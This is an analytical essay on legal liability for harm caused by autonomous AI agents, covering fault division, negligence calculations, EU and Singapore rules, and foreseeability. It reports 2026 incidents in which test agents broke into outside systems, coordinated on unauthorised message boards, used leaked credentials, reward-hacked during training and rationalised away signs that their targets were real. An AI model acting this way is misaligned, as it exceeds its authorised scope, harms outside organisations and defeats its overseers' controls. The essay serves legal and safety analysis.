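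The operator's choice of safeguards can also matter as much as the model, as it did in OpenAI's tests. A maker that supplies safeguards has a strong defense against a claim by an operator that removed them.

Contracts often move the loss back to the operator even where the law would put it on the maker. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, warns that firms using another company's AI model to test security "will be fully liable if something goes wrong". In his view, such a firm could sue the AI vendor but would have a tiny chance of winning, because of contractual disclaimers and limits on liability (Lyons, 2026, *Excuses like 'AI did it' don't exist*).

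"Fully liable" is too strong as a general statement, since the victim would often have to prove that the firm was negligent. A disclaimer also binds only the parties who agreed to it, so the victim can still sue the vendor if the law allows a claim for that kind of loss. The warning is realistic, however, about what happens between the firm and its vendor.

Gabison and Xian think makers and operators could legitimately use such contracts to bargain over who bears which risk, once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable by default. That may work between two large companies, but a small firm that accepts a maker's standard terms has not bargained.

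### Dividing the loss from one deletion

In the earlier example, a company's file agent followed a link into a client's storage and deleted files it took for duplicates. Say that the client spends €100,000 reconstructing its records, and that three companies made mistakes:

- The maker knew from testing that the agent treated linked folders as the customer's own. It sold the agent without a confirmation step or a warning.
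- The operator ran the agent from an account with full control over the client's storage, although the job did not require it.
- A tool supplier sold the connector that carries the agent's commands to the storage service. Its documentation promised that deleted files would stay recoverable for 30 days, but the connector erased them at once.

Avoiding any one of these mistakes would have saved the records. Each mistake therefore passes the "but for" test, and no company can avoid responsibility by blaming the others. Courts divide fault without a formula, usually by considering how serious each lapse was and how much it contributed to the loss. The table gives one plausible division and shows how it might change with the facts.

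| Facts | Maker | Operator | Tool supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| The maker warned clearly about linked folders, and the operator ignored the warning | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| The maker built in a confirmation step and explained it, and the operator switched it off | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| The operator allowed only reading, but the connector ignored the limit | 30% | 0% | 70% |

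The maker keeps a share of the responsibility in the second row because a warning does not fully replace a safer design. In the last row, the operator contained the agent properly and had no reason to expect the connector to fail.

The client may be able to recover the full €100,000 from the operator, with which it has a contract. On the first set of facts, the operator would then seek €40,000 from the maker and €20,000 from the tool supplier. If the maker's terms cap its liability at a year's fees of €5,000, the operator recovers only €25,000 and bears €75,000 of the loss, although it was only 40 per cent at fault. If the supplier has also gone bankrupt, the operator bears €95,000.

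The client could try to sue the maker directly, since the cap is in a contract the client never signed. But a court may reject a negligence claim for the cost of reconstructing records, because that is purely financial loss. The Product Liability Directive would not cover that cost, because the records are business records.

The result would be different if the agent had deleted a private person's photographs. If the agent was defective, its maker would owe that person the whole recoverable loss under the Directive, even though the operator was also careless. The maker could not rely on the cap. The recoverable loss might be only the cost of trying to restore the photographs. The maker could seek contributions from the other two companies. If its terms made the operator reimburse it for customers' claims, much of the cost could still fall on the operator.

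All of these outcomes depend on a reliable record of the agent's instructions, permissions and commands. If that record is missing or selective, Yao would let courts draw conclusions against the company that controlled the logging.

The 2026 incidents provide little guidance on how to divide responsibility between maker and operator, because the laboratories were mostly running their own models. OpenAI was both maker and operator when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it would have been responsible in either role. AISI ran other companies' models but found no resulting harm, so there was no loss to divide between them.

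The break-ins during Anthropic's tests come closer. Irregular, which supplied the test environment, was partly a tool supplier and partly an operator. A victim could blame Anthropic as maker for models that explained away signs that the target was real, and as operator for a prompt that set no scope. The victim could also blame Irregular for the open connection, and perhaps both companies for failing to check it. A contract between the companies might decide which finally paid, but it could not reduce what the victim was entitled to claim from either.

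## Does the duty grow with autonomy or with something else?

The best argument that an operator's duty should grow with autonomy is that when the operator stops approving each action, nobody checks the agent's actions beforehand, and a mistake can do damage for longer before anyone stops it. The agent usually takes more actions too, because the operator wants it to do more work.

In EngineerIT's *Responsible AI doesn't stop at the model*, Al-Ridhaa Khan, ICT manager at Hyperclear Tech Group, calls for stronger controls the more autonomy, access and impact an agent has, and the harder its actions are to reverse. He does not think a person must approve every action, since that would often remove much of the value of automation. Autonomy is one of these four factors, and some hypothetical figures help to show how much it contributes.

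### A clerk, a monitor and 4,000 actions a day

Suppose each action by a company's file agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying something worth $200,000, so the expected harm per unchecked action is $2. At first the agent takes 50 actions a day, and a clerk who reviews each one catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones, which leaves an expected harm of $10 a day. The company then drops the review and lets the agent take 4,000 actions a day, which raises the expected harm to $8,000 a day.

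A monitoring system that costs $1,000 a day would stop 80 per cent of the remaining harm. While the clerk is reviewing 50 actions, the system would prevent $8 of harm a day, so the Hand formula doesn't require it. With 4,000 unreviewed actions it would prevent $6,400 a day, and a company without it would be careless. If the most the agent could destroy were worth $20, even 4,000 unreviewed actions would cause only 80 cents of expected harm a day. The company would then have no duty to install the system at either stage, although the agent would be just as autonomous.

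Expected harm rose 800-fold when the company changed its practice. The extra actions account for a factor of 80 and the lost review for a factor of ten. Neither change alone would have justified the monitor's cost. The monitor would have prevented $640 of harm a day if the clerk had somehow reviewed all 4,000 actions as well as before, and $80 a day if the agent had taken only 50 actions without review.

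The company may not have to bring the clerk back. Suppose the clerk's time costs $1 per action. The table shows the daily cost of each precaution plus the expected harm that remains.

| Precaution | 50 actions a day | 4,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $8,000 |
| Clerk reviews every action | $60 | $4,800 |
| Monitor | $1,020 | $2,600 |
| Both | $1,052 | $5,160 |

The clerk is the cheapest option at 50 actions, but the monitor is at 4,000. At the higher volume, adding the clerk to the monitor would cost $4,000 and prevent only another $1,440 of harm. An operator can therefore replace a human check with a suitable alternative without being careless.

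In these figures, each mistake is a separate accident, but an agent that misreads an instruction may repeat the mistake with every action. If it takes 4,000 actions spread over 24 hours, staff who notice after an hour have about 170 to undo, compared with 2,000 after 12 hours, so a fast alarm is more useful than an equally accurate slow one.

Precautions that an operator pays for once become easier to justify as the number of actions grows. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs. If each had cost its victim $200,000, another invented figure, the average harm would have been about $8.50 a run. That is too little to justify paying a person to watch every run, though it might justify an automated monitor. The total harm would have been $1.2 million, enough to justify a very thorough check of the internet connection. Anthropic did not know the rate of break-ins beforehand,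 but a check would have been worth its cost even at a much lower rate.

Greater autonomy can also make precautions more expensive. Kolt expects highly capable agents to be costly to monitor, especially if they work faster and on a larger scale than people can. If the monitor in the example cost $7,000 a day, the formula would no longer require the operator to use it, and the operator would seem to have a weaker duty because its agent was harder to monitor.

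But the formula applies to every available precaution, including narrower permissions and a cap on actions. Cutting the agent's actions from 4,000 a day to 1,000 would prevent $6,000 of expected harm, so the operator should do it unless each lost action was worth more than $2. A court would probably be reluctant to set such a cap, just as it would be reluctant to limit how many times AISI ran its test. It would find it easier to say that the agent should not have had access to the $200,000 files.

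### A thermostat, a scanner and two agents

The duty can also grow while autonomy stays the same, as it did when AISI gave more capable models the same open internet access it had allowed earlier ones. It can shrink if an agent becomes more reliable. If the file agent made a harmful mistake once in ten million actions instead of once in 100,000, its 4,000 unreviewed actions would cause $80 of expected harm a day. The company would then have no duty to use the $1,000 monitor, even though no person was checking the agent's actions.

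The table compares four systems on the measures that affect the calculation.

| | Thermostat | Vulnerability scanner | Office agent | Cyber-capable test agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it does without approval | Turns one heater on and off | Sends thousands of probes from a list | Reads, moves and deletes files | Chooses its own methods and sometimes its own targets |
| Review beforehand | Someone sets the temperature | Someone can read the whole list | Varies with the settings | Someone sets the task but cannot list the steps |
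| Delay before someone notices a mistake | Minutes or hours | Often minutes, if a target crashes | Until someone needs the file | Days to months in several 2026 cases |
| Access | One heater | The addresses on the list | Whatever its account can open | Whatever it can reach or break into |
| Plausible serious harm | A frozen pipe | A stopped production line | Lost or leaked records | Break-ins at several outside organisations |
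| Reversibility | Usually easy | A restart often works | Easy with good backups, except for leaks | Nobody can recall stolen data |

A thermostat acts without human approval wherever it is installed, but its owner's duty depends on the harm a failure could cause. In a living room, the owner need do very little. In a vaccine store, the same thermostat needs an alarm and perhaps a backup, because a failure could spoil the whole stock. A duty that depended only on the absence of human approval would be far too demanding for the owner of a living-room thermostat. The risk graph for machinery leaves out autonomy for much the same reason.

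The scanner may take more actions in an hour than the office agent takes in a week, but this volume matters less because one review of its list covers every probe. The office agent is harder to rate because most of its entries depend on how the operator sets it up. If it can only read a few folders, it is not much more dangerous to the files than a search engine, but if it controls a client's storage and there are no backups, it can do serious damage with one command. The test agent scores high on every row, so even a short test may justify precautions that would be excessive in an office.

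Access is usually the easiest of these measures for an operator to change. Kolt suggests dividing liability among those who build, deploy and use agents partly by how well each could have prevented the harm. By that standard, an operator that chose broad permissions is more responsible than one that could not change its agent's permissions.

Kolt is more cautious about letting the duty grow with skill. American agency law expects more care from an agent with special skills, which suggests a higher standard for an AI agent built for a particular field. Kolt worries that large developers would respond by avoiding specialised agents and leaving them to companies with fewer resources, whose agents might be less safe. The concern is reasonable for a medical agent, for example, because skill mostly makes its work safer. It is less persuasive for a hacking agent, because its useful skills also make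 it dangerous to outsiders, and the operator can reduce that danger by containing it.

### What the AI Act and Singapore's framework count

The EU's AI Act bases the duty of human oversight partly on autonomy, but only for high-risk AI systems. Article 14(3) requires oversight of these systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The high-risk category includes systems for hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products.

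The maker, which the Act calls the provider, must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the operator to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, overrule it, and stop it safely.

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that the Act has no legal category for agents. They argue that the rules for an agent depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. They classify an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but generally not one that writes, tests and commits code. The Act would therefore require human oversight of the hiring agent even if a manager approved every rejection, but usually not of a coding agent that worked unattended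 all night. Autonomy affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs, but has little effect on whether the Act requires oversight.

A draft European standard on risk management would also require providers to consider a system's autonomy and how much it adapts during use. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If they are right, such agents are unlawful for high-risk uses regardless of how much human oversight they have.

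The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators of high-risk systems to follow the maker's instructions and monitor the system. They must also assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training, authority and support, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the maker or distributor and the authorities.

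None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending law of July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

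The cyber-capable test agent would probably not be subject to these duties even after they take effect. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a test on the live internet might fall outside it. Even then, Articles 14 and 26 would apply only to a high-risk system, and hacking tests are not among the listed high-risk uses. The Act's oversight rules are therefore least likely to cover the system that scores highest in the table above.

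Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote guidance specifically for AI agents. The government launched it at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). An update on 20 May added case studies and advice on agents that work together or come from other companies, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports.

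In the framework, risk depends on factors such as what actions an agent can take, whether they are reversible, and how autonomous the agent is. IMDA advises organisations to set boundaries at the planning stage, for instance by limiting an agent's tools and its access to outside systems. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* lists further factors, including how much error the field can tolerate, whether the agent can see sensitive data, and how complex the task is. It also mentions giving each agent its own identity, tied to a supervising agent or user, to make its actions traceable.

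This list is much closer to the measures in the table than the AI Act's categories are, and it applies equally well to coding agents and hiring agents. However, the framework is guidance and does not itself make anyone liable, though a court might treat it as evidence of reasonable care.

### Duties to achieve a result and duties to take care

Autonomy can change what an operator must do only if the operator's duty is to take care. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, contrast duties of care with duties to achieve a specified outcome. An organisation breaches an outcome duty whenever the outcome does not occur, in theory regardless of the reason. It breaches a duty of care only if it did too little to prevent the failure.

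Their clearest example of outcome duties is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must follow the law's principles and be able to show that it has done so. Letting an agent make some of those decisions is itself a decision by the organisation. Suppose the file agent found customers' addresses and used them to compile a marketing list that nobody had requested. The company could not avoid responsibility by saying the list was the agent's idea.

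The Dutch tax authority tried a similar defence after its automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority then recovered debts from them in a way that did lasting damage. It argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument because an organisation is responsible for using such a system's output.

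An outcome duty would apply the same rule to the company in the worked example at 50 actions and at 4,000. If the company had to pay for every destroyed file, its expected bill would rise from $10 a day to $8,000. Like strict liability, this would give it a reason to buy the monitor.

Outcome duties are less absolute in practice than they look. Reed and colleagues observe that regulators often treat organisations more leniently if they followed the regulators' guidance. Regulators also expect organisations to manage risk through internal procedures. These can reduce failures but not rule them out, so a severe penalty for an isolated failure is hard to justify. Reed and colleagues describe the result as "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but falls short of a guarantee. Autonomy may therefore still affect the duty, since a regulator could expect more safeguards around an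 agent than around a clerk.

Most of the operator's duties in Article 26 are based on a duty of care, as negligence is, because the right amount of training or monitoring depends on what the system does. Reed and colleagues regard the duty to suspend a risky system as an exception, since it is absolute once it arises. But it arises only when the operator has reason to think there is a risk. An operator that watches its system less closely will have fewer such reasons, so this duty, like strict liability, can favor operators that know less. One way to remove that advantage would be to ask what the operator would have known if it had monitored as Article 26 requires.

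A duty of care also requires a standard for judging the agent's performance. Until better measures exist, Reed and colleagues suggest that an AI system should do at least as well as a human would in the same situation. This standard works for a single decision, but it can miss the effect of volume. Suppose the clerk, filing by hand, would destroy something valuable as often as the agent does, once in every 100,000 actions. The agent then meets the standard, but it does in one day what would take the clerk 80 days. A court that compared them one action at a time would find nothing wrong with the agent and would overlook the $6,400 of harm a day that the monitor could have prevented.

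### The clerk who approves everything

If the duty depends on how many actions a person approves, an operator can easily reduce it by giving a clerk an "approve" button and 4,000 requests a day. The clerk would have about seven seconds for each request in an eight-hour day without breaks, but on paper the agent would have very little autonomy. An operator that replaced the clerk with a good monitor would then appear to have a greater duty than one that kept the clerk for show.

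This objection defeats a duty that depends on whether a person is present, but not one that depends on how much harm the person prevents. Suppose the hurried clerk catches 5 per cent of harmful actions. The expected harm is still $7,600 a day, and the monitor would prevent $6,080 of it, so the operator has a duty to use the monitor with or without the clerk. With only the monitor, the expected harm is $1,600 a day, about a fifth of what it is with only the clerk.

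Current rules partly adopt this approach. Reed and colleagues accept that people who are meant to make the final decision may rubber-stamp the AI's suggestions, and they hold the organisation responsible for preventing this through training and procedures. Under Article 14, the maker must help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Fintech News Singapore reports that IMDA also names this risk, which can arise when a system has worked reliably in the past. Article 26 requires overseers to have real authority, which would be hard to reconcile with a job in which the clerk gets into trouble for refusing a request.

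It is harder to show that a particular reviewer is only a token. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. The clerk has a training certificate, written instructions and a stop button, so he or she could easily pass a checklist. Reed and colleagues criticise the AI Act because its detailed procedures tend to turn compliance into this kind of box-ticking.

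The operator could learn more by slipping known mistakes into the requests and counting how many the clerk refuses. Even without this test, a log of thousands of approvals a few seconds apart, with almost no refusals, is good evidence that nobody was reading the requests. A victim could ask for that log in a lawsuit.

The objection is strongest against rules with a sharp threshold. If a rule applies only when no human takes part in a decision, an operator may be able to escape it by adding one inattentive reviewer, or at least to dispute whether that person counts. A sliding scale gives operators less reason to do this, because a reviewer who catches few errors reduces the duty only slightly.

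It also lets an operator use its reviewers where they are most useful. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists human accountability "at critical points" among the framework's four steps. The company could let the monitor handle routine changes and send the clerk only deletions outside the agent's own folders. At 40 of those a day, the clerk would have 12 minutes for each.

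## Could the operator have foreseen what a learned system would do?

An operator needs some idea of what an agent might do before it can compare a monitor's cost with the harm it would prevent. The operator of a vulnerability scanner can read the scanner's list of probes. Nobody wrote such a list for the agents of 2026, and their behaviour surprised even the companies that had trained them. An operator facing a negligence claim may therefore argue that no reasonable person would have expected what happened.

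### An oil spill, a lamp and a break-in

English courts take the usual test from two appeals decided in London, one from Australia and one from Scotland. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire about two days later and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that those in charge of the ship could not reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. They should have expected it to foul the wharf, but the Privy Council held that this did not make them liable for the fire, which was a different kind of damage.

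In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street, under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore. A lamp fell down the hole and exploded, and the younger boy, who was eight, suffered severe burns. The House of Lords held the Post Office responsible because it should have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child, even though nobody could have foreseen that an explosion would cause the burns.

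The result can depend on how broadly a court describes the harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slid into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The factory should have expected a splash, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and dismissed the claim. The decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*.

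The break-in at Hugging Face can also be described more or less broadly, which affects whether it counts as foreseeable. Every software accident would be foreseeable if the description were only "software causes harm". Nobody could have foreseen an event described as narrowly as "hundreds of agents, each meant to work alone, find a way to exchange messages and attack a company to learn how their test is marked". A description between these two is "an agent told to break into systems breaks into the wrong one".

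The middle description is about right because it matches the danger the precautions guarded against. OpenAI says its network controls were meant to prevent, among other things, "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity". A company that builds a barrier against a danger can hardly claim later that the danger was unimaginable. OpenAI had also published a safety policy in April 2025 that defined a "critical" level of hacking ability. The definition, quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

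"The wrong one" is slightly misleading because it suggests mistaken identity. That fits one of Anthropic's incidents, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, but OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was not their target. In *Hughes*, however, the kind of harm depended on what happened to the boy. By that standard, an agent's reason for breaking in is part of how the harm came about, not the kind of harm, so "an agent breaks into an outsider's system" covers both cases.

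On that description, the kind of break-in seen in both companies' tests was foreseeable. Anthropic could still argue that it thought the environment had no internet connection, but that is an argument about a human misunderstanding, and courts have long experience of deciding whether a careful company would have discovered such a mistake.

Other conduct is harder to classify. The agent that put harmful code on a public software library first needed an email address, which required a phone number. To buy a number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, according to Anthropic. It failed, but if it had spent a stranger's money, a court would have had to decide whether theft is a different kind of harm from a break-in or an ordinary result of one.

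### What the settings invited and what training added

On one reading of the 2026 incidents, the agents did what their settings encouraged. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour, and some of their findings support this reading. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that impossible exercises drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The exercises involved flaws in existing software, so agents often thought of downloading other versions of it, which led them to the package store. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises are impossible, well above the 22 per cent that OpenAI's models had never solved.

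OpenAI found that the more reasoning agents were allowed, the more likely they were to join the message board. An operator makes cheating more likely, whatever model it uses, if it sets an impossible task, allows days for it and monitors little of what happens.

But the same investigation contradicts the claim that the agents simply did as they were told. Their instructions limited them to one specified flaw in each target and warned that any other method would fail. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended, and found none that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

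About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. At least one refused because it thought the activity was malicious. A few considered alerting a person, but none did.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They worried that it described the agents' reasoning too charitably, but a bias in the agents' favor gives little reason to doubt that the agents knew they were out of bounds.

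The other reading starts from how the agents learned these habits. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. This includes shortcuts, a problem known as *reward hacking*. Herbosch's article mentions a textbook example, a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects dust in order to collect it again.

OpenAI found similar shortcuts in the training of the models that attacked Hugging Face. One exercise asked an agent to recreate software it could test but not see. The agent found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and got full marks. In another exercise, an agent had to make a post on a practice social network show a particular time, but the page had no setting for that. The agent gave itself administrator control of the machine and changed the time directly, which also earned a reward.

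In one of the main model's training runs, this sort of probing became more common over time. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks agents began sending unauthorised messages because it had taught them to work together using an official messaging tool.

This account comes only from OpenAI, because the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the training. A rising rate also doesn't establish how much the rewarded shortcuts contributed to the attack. But the explanation is plausible, and it was awkward for OpenAI to publish.

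"Misconfigured" is therefore an incomplete description. A list of every setting OpenAI chose for the July tests would not explain why so many agents recognised a limit and crossed it.

Casey Newton of Platformer makes a similar point in response to readers who told him that an agent's only intent comes from its prompt. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that AI companies are responsible for their models but do not fully control them. In his view, nobody programmed the models to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI trained them to achieve objectives and then left them unattended for days.

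Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, objects to regulating AI companies as if they sold "souped-up word processors". In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), she compares them with chemical plants and laboratories that handle deadly germs, whose internal work is dangerous before they sell anything. Neither Newton nor Toner gives operators an excuse. Laboratories cannot fully control germs either, so they have to contain them.

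### Changing the model and changing the settings

Anthropic at first blamed its own incidents more on the harness and operations than on the models. Yet its three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. It assumed the company was a permitted target because it could reach it and the name matched.
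- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its harmful code would be wrong if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica. When it later realised its mistake, it stopped.

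The three models were doing different exercises, so this was not a fair comparison. Anthropic saw some sign that more advanced models behave better, but its later work weakened this. When it re-ran the internal model from points in the same incident, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance.

Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario offers a better comparison, because each model faced the same situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. This difference must come mostly from the models. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

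OpenAI instead kept the task the same and changed the settings. Replacing the generic instructions it uses for research models with the instructions and harness from its products reduced its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI says only that the tendency "can" fall that far. Its report attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness for Codex, its programming agent, in another. Even a much smaller reduction would mean that the operator's choices matter a great deal.

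An operator's settings change how likely a learned behaviour is, but they do not specify it. Suppose 2 per cent of agents would attack outside infrastructure under generic instructions, and 0.02 per cent would under the product's instructions. Among 20,000 agents, the product's instructions would reduce the number of attackers from 400 to four. An operator that left them out without a good reason would have been careless about the 396 attackers they would have prevented. Even with them, the operator would have to expect about four attackers and would need containment for those.

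### The responsibility gap

Some scholars think this kind of unpredictability means that a machine can cause harm without anyone being at fault. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, including the ability to predict what it will do. The maker and operator of a machine that changes its own rules as it learns may lose that control. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

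The law professor Andrew Selbst raised a related problem for negligence in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), which is mainly about tools that advise people. Users want such a tool because it finds patterns they cannot see, but this also means they may be unable to tell when an answer is wrong. If a scanner wrongly clears a patient, it is hard to say what a careful doctor should have noticed.

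Herbosch replies that these worries mostly come from overstating how exceptional new technology is. A doctor can foresee that a diagnostic tool will sometimes miss a tumour, and the owner of a self-driving car can foresee a collision. A court can therefore judge the doctor's decision to rely on the tool like any other decision to take a risk, by asking whether the risk was reasonable.

Herbosch is right about foreseeability, but this does not fully answer Selbst. A doctor may know that a tool will misread one scan in a thousand but have no way to find out which one. If checking every scan would cost too much and using the tool is better than not using it, the doctor has not been careless, and a patient harmed by a misreading gets no compensation. Selbst's problem is less serious for an operator that can limit what its agent reaches, because a network filter doesn't require anyone to recognise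 a bad decision when the agent makes it.

Matthias's gap is also smaller if we look at the operator's earlier decisions rather than the agent's act. OpenAI controlled the length of the runs, the connection to the package store and the decision to restart the tests on 7 July, even though it did not control the agents' choice of Hugging Face. Part of the gap remains. If an operator took every reasonable precaution and its agent still broke into a company, nobody would be at fault, and under negligence the company would bear its own loss. That already happens when a careful driver has an accident, but it might happen more often with agents.

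Herbosch's reply also assumes that AI is limited to specific tasks, which lead to "readily identifiable" harms. He concedes that more autonomous systems might make even the category of harm unpredictable. His description of AI was soon outdated, as the agents of 2026 were much less specialised. In one exercise, a single agent went from hunting for software flaws to opening accounts and looking for money. The more kinds of work an agent can do, the more harms its operator has to consider, and the more likely a reasonable operator is to miss one.

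### Is unpredictability itself foreseeable?

If an operator says its agent's behavior was a surprise, an obvious reply is that the operator knew the agent was unpredictable and should have expected surprises. Toner's article seems to support this, calling it an "open secret" among AI developers that they had long expected an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Toner wrote a week after OpenAI's disclosure, when it was easier to claim such an expectation, but developers had been publishing research on reward hacking for about a decade.

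If knowing that an agent is unpredictable made everything it did foreseeable, the foreseeability requirement would disappear and negligence would move close to strict liability. An operator that knows only that something may go wrong also has little guidance on whether to protect a client's files, a police website or a pipeline.

A narrower argument for foreseeability is more convincing. The operator may not know what the agent will do, but it usually knows the agent's task, skills and access, which together limit the likely harms. An agent that is good at hacking, has been told to attack something and has a possible route to the internet might well break into an outside system. If an agent can only read one folder, it might misreport the contents, but its operator would have little reason to expect a break-in.

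A second case about the fire in Sydney shows how little an operator may need to foresee. The owners of two ships damaged at the wharf also sued, with different evidence about the oil. In 1966 the Privy Council found that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a slight risk that the oil could catch fire on water. Stopping the spill would have been easy and cost nothing, so it was careless to ignore even a slight risk.

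The general unpredictability of a learned system is a good reason for its operator to take cheap, broad precautions and a weaker reason to take expensive ones. Suppose a break-in would cost its victim $5 million, and a $2,000 check that the test network is sealed would prevent it. The check is worth its cost if the chance of a break-in is more than 1 in 2,500, and an operator can see that the chance is probably higher than that without knowing how its agent would get out. If the precaution were a physically separate network costing $500,000, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 10, and the operator could reasonably want evidence of that risk before paying for it.

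Toner adds that the best scientists still do not know how to prevent such incidents. This is mainly true of training a model that never tries to break out. Engineers already know how to disconnect a network, so the principle that nobody is negligent for failing to do the impossible gives the operator limited help.

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. Rarity is a weaker excuse for an operator that runs many agents, and OpenAI's July tests involved tens of thousands. If each agent independently had a one in 20,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would do so is about 63 per cent. One agent was enough to involve many, because more than 50 others were using the main board within a few hours. By July, OpenAI also had evidence that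 this could happen, since its responders had seen agents using an earlier board on 27 June.

### What earlier incidents put operators on notice of

OpenAI's own records contained more specific warnings. On 8 May, an agent in training could not open some files it needed for a spreadsheet and tried to attack the package store to get online. On 13 May, another used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. On 26 May, agents found six more such credentials and used them to create a repository and a small web application on Hugging Face.

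OpenAI has found no evidence that these events were connected with the July attack. They still matter because they involved the same kind of conduct and affected the same company seven weeks earlier. OpenAI does not say that the team that noticed the message board in May also knew about the credentials. A claimant would have to argue that a careful operator would have investigated what the team had seen and found the rest.

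Anthropic had warnings too. It says in its September assessment that testing before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and that it had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution. But it had already published milder examples. Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation, although it had earlier called the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer for users' credentials. Anthropic concludes that the incidents were more severe than these examples but not a new kind of failure. That conclusion could hurt it in court, because a defendant who should have foreseen the kind of harm is generally liable even if the harm is greater than anyone expected.

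Once an incident is public, other operators can less easily claim that they could not have foreseen a similar one. The classic English example is *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). In 1947, two hospital patients were paralysed after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in its glass containers. The hospital was not negligent, because nobody knew at the time that this could happen. A textbook warned of the danger in 1951, and the judges made clear that a hospital that stored anaesthetic in the same way after that would be negligent.

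Each disclosure in 2026 removed a different excuse.

| Published | What it revealed | What became harder to say |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July, OpenAI | Agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about | "We knew of no way out, so we assumed there was none" |
| 30 July, Anthropic | A test network that two companies thought was sealed was open | "Our supplier set it up, so we didn't check" |
| 26 August, OpenAI | Training had rewarded agents for getting round limits | "Nobody told it to do that" |
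| 9 September, Anthropic | Models explained away evidence that their targets were real | "We expected it to stop when it saw the target was real" |
| 9 October, Anthropic | Agents worked around restrictions on ordinary websites | "This only happens in hacking tests" |

How much an operator should have learned from these reports depends on who it is. Herbosch argues that the better informed an operator is, the more care it owes. An AI company or a security firm should have read OpenAI's technical report within days. A dental practice that uses an agent to book appointments could not be expected to read it and would normally rely on the maker's warnings.

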